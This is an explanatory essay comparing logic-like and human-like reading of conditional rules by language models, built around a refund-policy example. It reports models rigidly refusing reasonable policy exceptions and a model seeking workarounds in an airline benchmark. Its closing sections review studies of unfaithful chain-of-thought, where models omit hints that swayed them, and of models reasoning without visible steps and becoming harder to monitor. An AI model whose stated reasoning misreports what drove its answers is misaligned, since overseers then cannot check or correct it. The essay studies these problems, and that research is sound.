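A model that reasons like a person can allow for exceptions that nobody wrote down, while one that reasons like a logician gives answers that are easier to check. Which deserves more trust depends on whether the user needs an answer that is right, predictable, or the same however the question is worded. A model can have some of these qualities without the others. For example, a model that refused every refund request would be predictable and unaffected by wording, but it would often be wrong.

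### A refund policy read in two ways

Suppose a shop gives a model the instruction "If the item is returned within 30 days, refund it." A model that reasons like a logician would apply the sentence exactly as written, while one that reasons like a person would also consider what the shop probably meant. The table lists predictions for each, not test results, based on how logicians and people treat other conditionals.

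| What happened | Logic-like model | Human-like model |
|---|---|---|
| A working blender comes back on day 10 | Refund | Refund |
| The blender arrived broken and comes back on day 10 | Refund | Refund |
| The customer dropped the blender and sends it back on day 10 | Refund | Probably refuse |
| A working blender comes back on day 40 | Nothing follows | Refuse |
| The blender arrived broken and comes back on day 40 | Nothing follows | Possibly refund |

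Refunding the customer who dropped the blender follows from the shop's rule by modus ponens. A person would probably hesitate, because the damage is a disabling condition that the shop forgot to mention. Byrne's participants hesitated in a similar way when they read about the library's opening hours.

On day 40, a model that reasons like a logician has no instruction to follow, because inferring that there is no refund would be denying the antecedent. A person would usually take the shop to mean that refunds stop after 30 days, but might make an exception for a blender that never worked.

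So a literal reader can be lenient. Under the literal reading here, the customer who dropped the blender gets paid, and there is no reason to turn away the late customer.

### The case for reasoning like a person

The main argument for trusting a model that reasons like a person is that written rules are incomplete. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) borrow a point from the economics of contracts. A complete contract would specify what each side owes in every possible situation, and writing one would cost too much. Whoever applies an incomplete rule has to fill the gaps, and a model that fills them as people do is more likely to do what the rule's author wanted.

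Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) suggest in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* that it may be a strength when models fail to obey strict symbolic rules in their use of language, because people produce and understand sentences through flexible patterns that depend on context.

The objection is that a model that shares people's assumptions will also share their mistakes, and people may not notice them. Suppose the law requires a shop to refund anything returned within 30 days, whatever its condition. A human-like model refuses a refund to a customer who dropped a blender, because it assumes the rule excludes damage the customer caused. The manager reviews the decision, makes the same assumption and approves it.

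*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measured one such shared mistake. It compared models' predictions with a large set of real human decisions and found that the models, which included GPT-4o, predicted more rational choices than people actually made. People make the same assumption about each other. If a shop used such a model to estimate how many customers would miss the 30-day deadline, the number might be too low and still seem reasonable to the manager.

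*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, a 2025 paper, compared participants in business experiments with models playing the part of people. The models reproduced the direction of people's biases, but their decisions were closer to the optimum on average.

People are also more forgiving of mistakes that a person might make. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) showed 905 current or expecting parents useless answers from a real parenting chatbot. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat and advice on baby food are both useless, but the first is a more understandable mistake. Among answers that parents had rated equally useless, the less understandable ones reduced trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen the less understandable answers chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles,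 compared with 49% of the other parents.

This experiment measured how much people trusted the chatbot, not how trustworthy it was. Human-like mistakes can preserve people's trust in a model without making its answers more useful. Fluent writing and citations can have a similar effect. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that they can hide factual errors from human evaluators.

### The case for reasoning like a logician

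A logical decision is easy to audit. A manager needs only the policy and the date to check that the customer who dropped the blender should get a refund under the policy as written. The decision also shouldn't depend on whether the item is a blender or a wedding dress, or on how sympathetic the customer sounds. Models that call an argument valid because its conclusion is believable, as some did in the syllogism tests, could let such details affect their decisions.

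One way to get these benefits is to have a separate program do the logic. In *LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model picks out the relevant rules and translates them into a logic program that specifies which exceptions override which rules. A reasoning engine runs the program, and a model uses the results to give the final answer. For the shop, the program might contain a rule to refund anything returned within 30 days and an overriding rule not to refund items the customer has damaged.

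The system improved performance by 11.84% overall in tests on contracts, tax law, clinical trials and the rules of *Dungeons & Dragons*. It beat the best alternative method by up to 13.2% on "if this, then that" statements, but by at most 5.5% on rules with exceptions.

The engine can only apply exceptions that someone has written down. If the shop's policy leaves out damage, a correct translation will too. The translation can also lose information, because the system discards any part of the program that doesn't run. A manager could check every step of the logic and still not notice that an exception in the original policy is missing.

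#### How models apply policies with exceptions

Another objection to logic-like models is that they misread ordinary instructions. The models that concluded a woman in Stockholm was not in Sweden are an extreme case. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues provide evidence from situations much closer to the refund example.

In one scenario, a company accepts returned shirts only if they are in their original condition. A customer wants to return a shirt that was already torn when it arrived. Of the people asked, 72.7% would process the return, but the models usually refused. OpenAI's o1 explained that the shirt was "not being presented in its original condition".

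The full experiment compared 303 people with 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on ten scenarios, each with six versions that broke the policy to different degrees. People responded to the size of the violation. For example, 90.6% refused a delivery 15 miles outside the delivery area, but 59.6% approved one that was 0.01 miles outside. The models tended to refuse both. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 cases, and less often than Google's models, which were the most flexible, in 48.

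However, these results don't show that the models misunderstood "if". The shirt policy says "only if", so the torn shirt doesn't qualify. Many participants seem to have understood this too, and processed the return because the damage was not the customer's fault. They disagreed with the models about whether to follow the policy more than about what it meant.

We also can't tell from the results what the same models would do with the broken blender. A model that follows the policy literally should refund it, while one that merely tends to refuse requests should not. Rewording the shirt policy as "If the shirt is in its original condition, accept the return" would help separate these explanations, because a model that follows the policy literally could no longer conclude that the torn shirt must be refused.

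The majority's answer is not always right, either. The participants were members of the public, and DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals might follow policies more closely. They also note that following a policy rigidly may be better when an exception would have serious legal consequences.

The models' rigidity was hard to remove by prompting. When told to judge by consequences, GPT-4o still refused to spend $10.01 on flour for a friend who had set a limit of $10, reasoning that the friend might be upset. Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the average gap between GPT-4o-mini's refusal rates and people's by only 4 percentage points, from 45 to 41.

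Further training worked better. Training GPT-4o on 50 people's answers and explanations cut its gap from 43 points to 16, and on new scenarios the gap was still only 24 points. Training it on yes-or-no answers alone left a gap of 29 points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, training on yes-or-no answers alone worked slightly better than training with explanations.

#### Recognizing the purpose of a rule

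Models look much more human-like when the question is whether someone has broken a rule. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) used rules whose wording and purpose could conflict. In one case, a restaurant bans dogs to stop pets from disturbing customers. The wording bans even a well-behaved guide dog, which wouldn't disturb anyone, but allows a squawking parrot, which would.

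Both the wording and the purpose affected the judgments of people and of models, even in scenarios written after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the answers. In a second experiment with four newer models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the researchers also changed the instructions and reversed the rating scale. The models' ratings still correlated with people's, typically at about 0.91 and never below 0.77.

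The two sets of results are compatible. Nunes and colleagues stated the purpose of each rule and asked whether someone had broken it, whereas DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues gave the shirt policy without its purpose and asked for a decision. A model might recognize that refusing would defeat a policy's purpose and refuse anyway. Asking the same models both questions about the same policies would test this.

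Models can also fail to follow a clear condition. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested models on 707 long instructions for AI agents, with about 12 requirements each, some of which applied only under certain conditions. The best model tested followed fewer than 30% of the instructions perfectly. This measure is demanding, because a model that met each requirement 90% of the time would meet all 12 only about 28% of the time (0.9¹²) if its failures were independent. Still, a shop whose refund policy is one rule among many has to worry about models missing clear conditions as well as misreading ambiguous ones.

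### Can people predict what a model will do?

People predict what a model will do by asking what they would do themselves, even when the model is not human-like. This can mislead them, but it probably works better for a human-like model, which should make such a model easier to predict.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) asked 300 people to make nine economic choices and then predict what an AI chatbot would choose for a user. Accurate predictions earned a bonus. The table gives the averages for four of the choices.

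| Choice | People's choice | People's prediction of the model | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Cooperation in a game where each player earns more by not cooperating | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

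In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. People also expected the model to choose as they themselves would, so generous people predicted more generous choices. Experience with AI did not appear to make predictions more accurate. A second group of 300 people predicted other people's choices much more accurately than the first group predicted GPT-4o's.

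He and colleagues also show mathematically that improving a model can leave such users worse off. Suppose a user would be off by 10 tokens working alone and notices only a fifth of a model's error. A model that is off by 60 seems to be off by 12, so the user does the work. An improved model that is off by 40 seems to be off by 8, so the user hands the work over and ends up off by 40 instead of 10.

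This is a problem for models that are human-like in some ways and not in others. A manager who sees a model deal sensibly with broken blenders may trust it with late returns, which it might handle quite differently. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected nearly 19,000 examples of how people generalize from one of a model's answers to another. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because a few good answers had made people overconfident.

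Making a model *seem* less human may help people decide when to use it. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants repeatedly chose whether to give math problems to a person or to an AI that was better only at problems people find hard. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% when it was presented as a "black box". Only the presentation changed, not the AI's reasoning, so the result doesn't show that logic-like models are easier to predict.

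People's judgments are still of some use. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the results of scientific experiments, and they did better on the questions that people rated as easier. The models' own confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) likewise found that every model it tested was overconfident about solving programming tasks.

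Training users might also help. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) found that teaching people a model's patterns of failure helped them anticipate its errors, but did not find that it also improved the accuracy of people and model working together.

None of these experiments asked people to predict how a model would judge a conditional. In principle, someone who knew the refund policy and some logic could predict a perfectly logical model's answer in every row of the first table. But people often reject valid inferences such as modus tollens, so many users would probably predict some of its answers incorrectly without training.

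### Does rewording the question change the answer?

A model can be right about a policy when it is worded one way and wrong when it is worded another way. In *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) measure a model's consistency as the probability that its answers to two wordings of the same problem are both right or both wrong.

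Suppose two models each answer 80% of refund questions correctly. One is right about 80 of 100 questions in every wording and wrong about the other 20 in every wording, so its consistency is 100%. The other has an 80% chance of being right on each wording of every question. Its consistency is

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

Two models can have the same accuracy score even if one fails only on certain kinds of questions and the other could fail on any. A shop could learn which questions not to give the first model, but it could never be sure of any answer from the second. Srikanth and colleagues collected 7,782 rewordings of problems, some of which involved judging whether new information strengthens or weakens a conclusion. All the models they tested had room to improve.

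More recent results vary with the task and the model:

- *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that rewording questions reduced accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points in two small models.
- *RoParQ* (2025) found that larger models were usually more consistent, but not perfectly so.
- *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) pressed four models to abandon their answers, and found only moderate agreement between wordings in whether they gave in.
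- *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable change in four models' choices across 262 reworded decision problems. The rewordings kept every fact and the order of the options, so they were a fairly mild test.

A model's answer can depend on the surrounding text as well as the wording. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) asked models whether a scenario violated a given rule. The models found violations less often when the prompt contained all 57 rules than when it contained only the rule in question. A model that checks refunds against the shop's whole handbook might therefore miss violations it would catch if given only the refund policy.

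A logic-like model might be more consistent than one with matching bias when a sentence is reworded, because it responds to logical form rather than wording. But people often treat two sentences as equivalent when a logician would not. A shop might replace "If the item is returned within 30 days, refund it" with "Refund the item only if it is returned within 30 days" and think that nothing has changed. If a blender comes back on day 40, the first sentence leaves open whether to refund it, but the second rules out a refund. A logic-like model *should* change its answer here, and a test that treated the two sentences as paraphrases would count this as inconsistency.

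### Could the model say which reading it used?

A shop could ask for a model that states its interpretation instead of choosing between the two kinds. For the customer who dropped the blender, the model might write, "I read the policy as covering items in any condition, so I have approved the refund." The manager could then correct the reading without knowing how the model usually interprets "if". The model would need to do this only when different readings would lead to different decisions, as in the last three rows of the first table.

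This is an argument for a design, and there seems to be no published test of whether it works. The closest evidence shows why it might be useful. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examines a test in which models act as customer service agents for an airline. One rule forbids changes to the cheapest tickets, while another allows customers to upgrade them. The policy doesn't settle whether a customer may upgrade a ticket first and then change the flight.

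Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on ambiguities of this kind. GPT-5 succeeded in 32% of its attempts at these tasks and 65% at the others. It scored low partly because it interpreted the policy in a way that allowed workarounds, which it looked for more often than the other two models did. Kimi K2 Thinking tended to refuse them. Cao considers both approaches defensible, but only one was counted as correct for each task. If the models had stated how they read the policy, a reviewer could have distinguished a defensible interpretation from a mistake.

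Stating its reading would not make a model consistent. Results on the ambiguous tasks varied about 1.6 times as much between attempts as results on the other tasks, so a model might state one reading today and another tomorrow, though the manager would at least be able to see the change. The statement also helps only if the model used that reading, and its written explanation may not prove that it did.

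Cao recommends fixing the policy itself. A later version of the airline test instead changed the instructions for individual tasks, and it allowed the upgrade workaround in one task but refused it in another under the same clause. The shop could add "unless the customer damaged it" to settle the case of the dropped blender, but it would still need a rule for the blender that arrived broken and was returned on day 40.

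An experiment could compare managers who see only a model's decisions with managers who also see its stated readings. Both groups would predict the model's next decisions and choose which ones to overrule. The experiment should measure the quality of both the predictions and the final decisions, since Stringham and colleagues found that improving one does not necessarily improve the other.

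## Do a model's written explanations show how it judged a conditional?

A model's written explanation does not reliably show how it judged a conditional. A model can write a good argument for a rating it reached in some other way, and it can leave out something that changed its answer. In the most relevant study on conditionals, the two models whose ratings best matched people's also wrote the weakest explanations.

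Suppose a model rates "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" at 45 out of 100 and explains that socks have no effect on televisions. This explanation is plausible because it gives a sensible reason for a low rating, but it is *faithful* only if that reason helped produce the rating. If the model wrote 45 only because an earlier example in the prompt had that rating, the explanation would be just as plausible but not faithful.

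*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out four conditions for a faithful explanation. First, changing a step should be able to change the answer, so if the model wrote that socks *do* affect televisions, its rating should move. Second, the answer should depend on the written steps and not on a hidden factor, such as the example in the prompt. Third, the explanation should mention everything that made an important difference, though it need not describe every internal computation. Finally, the steps should be good reasoning. This condition is harder to defend, because a faithful report of a mistake would have to contain the mistake. Barez and colleagues call it less strict than the others.

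### What an "if" sentence takes for granted

Someone who says "If John flies to London, his sister will pick him up" takes for granted that John has a sister, whether or not he flies. Linguists call this a presupposition. But a listener who hears "If John is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit" might conclude that John owns a wetsuit, or only that he owns one if he is a diver. Linguists have argued for decades about how listeners choose between these two readings.

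On one account, listeners compare how likely John is to own a wetsuit in general with how likely he is to own one if he dives. Divers are much more likely to own wetsuits, so listeners conclude only that John has one *if* he dives. Flying to London doesn't make him more likely to have a sister, so they conclude that he has a sister whether or not he flies there.

In *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 90 conditionals. They chose 30 things a person might have, such as a smartphone, a brother or a wetsuit, and paired each with a relevant, a somewhat relevant and an irrelevant antecedent. For the wetsuit, the antecedents were that Jack is a scuba diver, that Tim likes swimming and that Sara likes coffee. Thirty people had already rated how likely such combinations were, to check that the materials differed as intended.

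In the main experiment, 120 people rated from 0 to 7 how likely it was that Jack, Tim or Sara had a wetsuit, assuming that the speaker was honest and reliable. Half also read a line of background, for example that Jack is from Ottawa. Four models rated the same sentences but had to reason step by step first.

Another model, a version of Claude Haiku, then judged each explanation against a checklist of 52 yes-or-no questions, or 59 when there was background to consider. It checked, for instance, whether the explanation identified the word that carried the presupposition ("his" in "his wetsuit") and whether the rating fitted the reasoning. A linguist wrote the first questions, Llama 3.1 8B helped produce more, and a linguist reviewed the final list.

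The table gives the results with background. The human averages are calculated from the study's regression estimates.

| | Relevant | Somewhat relevant | Irrelevant | Correlation with people | Checklist score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.4 | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 0.38 | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 0.30 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.4 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 0.26 | 61% |
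| GPT-5 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 6.2 | not significant | 63% |

The two small models ranked the sentences most similarly to people, but their explanations had the lowest checklist scores. GPT-5 and Gemini's explanations scored higher, though their ratings were less like people's. Azin and colleagues suggest that the small models matched people by picking up surface patterns in text, without working out what the speaker took for granted.

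The human-like ratings weren't very close to people's, however, with a modest correlation of 0.38. The models also rank differently when measured by their average distance from people's ratings. Llama was off by 1.14 points, Qwen by 1.32, GPT-5 by a similar 1.34, and Gemini by 1.90.

The table can also be read as showing that GPT-5's and Gemini's explanations fit their ratings quite well. Their explanations agreed best with linguistic theory, and their ratings agreed with it too. If listeners take an irrelevant antecedent to mean that the person simply has the thing, they should give their highest ratings in the irrelevant column. GPT-5 and Gemini did, but people gave their lowest ratings there, so on this reading people depart from the theory.

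For example, GPT-5 gave a rating of 6 both for the wetsuit of Jack, a diver, and for the wetsuit of Sara, who likes coffee. Azin and colleagues count this as a failure to consider relevance. But a 6 seems reasonable for Sara too, because she presumably has a wetsuit if an honest speaker mentions "her wetsuit" in a sentence about coffee. People's average rating was only about 3.7 when the item was unusual and the antecedent irrelevant. They may have doubted that a sensible speaker would say this, much as they penalize the sentence about the socks.

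### How much can the checklist show?

To check the judging model, two PhD students in linguistics marked 5% of the explanations themselves, answering 1,992 checklist questions. They agreed with each other 89% of the time and with the model 79% of the time. But two judges who each said "yes" to a random 55% of the questions, roughly the overall rate in this study, would agree about half the time. The model's agreement with the students was therefore a little under 60% of the way from chance to perfect.

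Whether this matters depends on what kind of mistakes the model made. Suppose it gave the wrong verdict on a random 20% of questions. An explanation that deserved a score of s would then receive, on average,

0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.6s.

Random mistakes would shrink every difference to 60% of its true size, so the 24-point gap between GPT-5 and Qwen in the table would correspond to a real gap of about 40 points. With nearly 10,000 verdicts per model, such mistakes are very unlikely to have produced the gap.

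Mistakes that favor one model are a bigger worry. If the judging model tended to answer "yes" for fluent explanations and "no" for clumsy ones, a 20% error rate would be more than enough to create a 24-point gap between two equally good reasoners. The students marked equal numbers of explanations from each model, so breaking down their disagreements by model would help show whether this happened.

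Even a perfect judge could grade only the written explanation. The checklist gives credit for considering the speaker's intentions and explaining the reasoning clearly, and larger models are better at writing this kind of explanation. Azin and colleagues accept that the scores may partly measure this skill. They also didn't ask people to explain their ratings, so we don't know how people would have scored. Someone might rate the sentences sensibly but fail most of the checklist by writing only "he probably has one".

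The paper is also inconsistent about the effect of background information. The text describes improvements in the small models' accuracy and handling of presuppositions, but the published scores for both fell when background was included, with accuracy down about 14 points. This doesn't affect the main comparison, because GPT-5 and Gemini scored well above the small models with or without background.

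### People's reasons for their card choices

People's explanations of their own reasoning are not always faithful either. In 1975, Wason and Evans asked people to explain their choices in the selection task. When the rule was "If A, then not 2", participants tended to choose the A and the 2, the correct cards, and to explain that these could prove the rule false. When the rule was "If A, then 2", many of the same people again chose the A and the 2, but explained that these could prove the rule true.

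Someone who had understood the first explanation should have applied it to the second rule and chosen the 7. Wason and Evans concluded that matching had guided the choices and that people had found reasons for them afterwards. In a follow-up the next year, the experimenters told different groups that different solutions were correct and asked each group to justify its solution. People justified whatever solution they were given, even a wrong one, and were generally very confident in their reasons.

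A model that chose cards by matching and then wrote a logical-sounding defense would therefore resemble people in both its choice and its explanation. But justifying an answer is different from thinking aloud while working it out, as people did with the marble problems. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that thinking aloud often gives some insight into how people reason. Lucas (2007) studied the selection task by recording what people said and tracking their eye and mouse movements.

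Barez and colleagues argue that it's fair to expect more of models than of people, because we can often check people's accounts against documents and other evidence, and people don't normally go through training that could separate what they say from what they think. We can also inspect a model's internal activity in ways that would be unacceptable with a person. These are good reasons to ask for more evidence from models, but they don't show that models' explanations are worse than people's.

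### Do reasoning models report what influenced them?

Reasoning models write their steps before answering, so their text is more like thinking aloud than a later justification. Researchers often test whether this text is faithful by adding a hint to the question, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the hint changes the model's answer, a complete explanation should mention the hint.

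In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 mentioned such hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3. In another 2025 test, which Barez and colleagues summarize, R1 mentioned the hint about 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 25%. Reasoning models' explanations therefore seem to include more of what influenced their answers, but they still leave out a great deal.

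Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without using hints. One warning sign was a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. They too found that reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can leave out a hint and still be accurate about the rest. They replaced the written steps with three dots in explanations that had failed the hint test. In many of their settings, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, which suggests that the steps had influenced the answer.

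Zaman and Srivastava also asked for many explanations of the same answer. When the hint came from a professor, Gemma 3 4B mentioned it in at least one of 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time. But a 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each attempt would be enough to produce that result (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), and a user normally sees only one attempt. When the hint was hidden in formatting or in the pattern of earlier answers, extra attempts made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a hint doesn't make the whole explanation false, but the omission can still mislead a reader who wants to know why the model changed its answer.

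The strongest evidence of unfaithful explanations comes from studying a model's internal activity. Barez and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Internally, it combined ordinary addition with a remembered pattern for adding numbers of about that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in school. Because its training text describes the Ramsey test, a model could similarly write that it judged a conditional by supposing the antecedent, even if it had done something else.

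How informative the steps are depends partly on how hard the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, the model that did best on Abe and colleagues' card problems. On easy questions that mainly required recall, they could read the final answer from a model's internal activity long before the text revealed it. On hard science questions, the models were more often still working out the answer as they wrote. When a model wrote that it was changing course, its internal activity usually changed too.

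Judging a single everyday conditional is probably more like the easy questions, so the steps a model writes for it may be among the least informative. That could explain why the models in ProbCOPA listed many alternatives but still gave extreme ratings. A model is more likely to need the written steps for a long chain of conditionals.

### Reasoning without visible steps

Written steps may be becoming a poorer guide to how models reason. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. In September, Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) described similar concerns among safety researchers about OpenAI's newest model at the time.

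In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers found that models reason better without written steps when their base models are better at predicting text. They also found that some later training makes models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they improve.

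None of these findings is specifically about conditionals. But a model that can solve hard problems without writing out steps can presumably judge one "if" sentence without them too, so a reader has less reason to assume that any steps it does write produced the rating.

Users may also not see a model's original reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI shows users summaries of its models' reasoning, and some Anthropic models omit the reasoning by default. A summary might leave out the sentence that explains a rating.

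Developers may be able to slow or reverse the trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training method that rewards written reasoning for being informative about the model's answer. The method helped in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and it made other models' reasoning more relevant to their final answers. But text can be informative about an answer without explaining it. If a model began by stating its rating, for example, readers could easily predict the rating but wouldn't learn how the model reached it.

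### Are logical steps easier to check?

A model's written explanations can be checked for logical validity. If a model writes "if she has an essay, she will study late; she will not study late; so she has no essay", a reader or a simple program can confirm that the conclusion follows without knowing anything about the woman.

Readers can check only part of a probabilistic argument. If a model's answer assumes a 60% chance that the library is open, they can check the arithmetic, but the 60% is a judgment they might reasonably disagree about. A rating of the conditional far below the model's own estimate of P(B|A) is also hard to score, because it could be a mistake or a relevance effect.

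A step can be valid without the model having used it, and readers are bad at telling whether the model used a step, even when the steps are simple. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 people the steps that two reasoning models had written for easy arithmetic problems. For each of 50 marked sentences, participants had to say which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would have changed it. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

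In one problem, about a man named James who runs 60-meter sprints, the marked sentence said that each sprint is 60 meters. Without the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", the model went on to something else instead. Removing an earlier sentence made no difference, even though it had stated the distance.

This result concerns which sentence came next, not whether the final answer would have changed. Removing a remark like "let me break this down" may only lead a model to present the same calculation in a different order. The problems were also easy, and the models solved all of them. The steps may matter more when a problem is hard. Still, the experiment shows that a reader can follow every line of an argument and misjudge how the model used it.

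One advantage of probabilistic steps is that researchers can change a number and see how far the answer moves. For example, they could change a written estimate of P(B|A) from 95% to 20%, then let the model continue and rate the conditional. This requires no access to the model's internal activity. Barez and colleagues warn that edited text can be unlike anything the model would have written, which may itself affect the answer. Researchers should therefore also try edits that keep the meaning the same, such as replacing "95%" with "95 out of 100".
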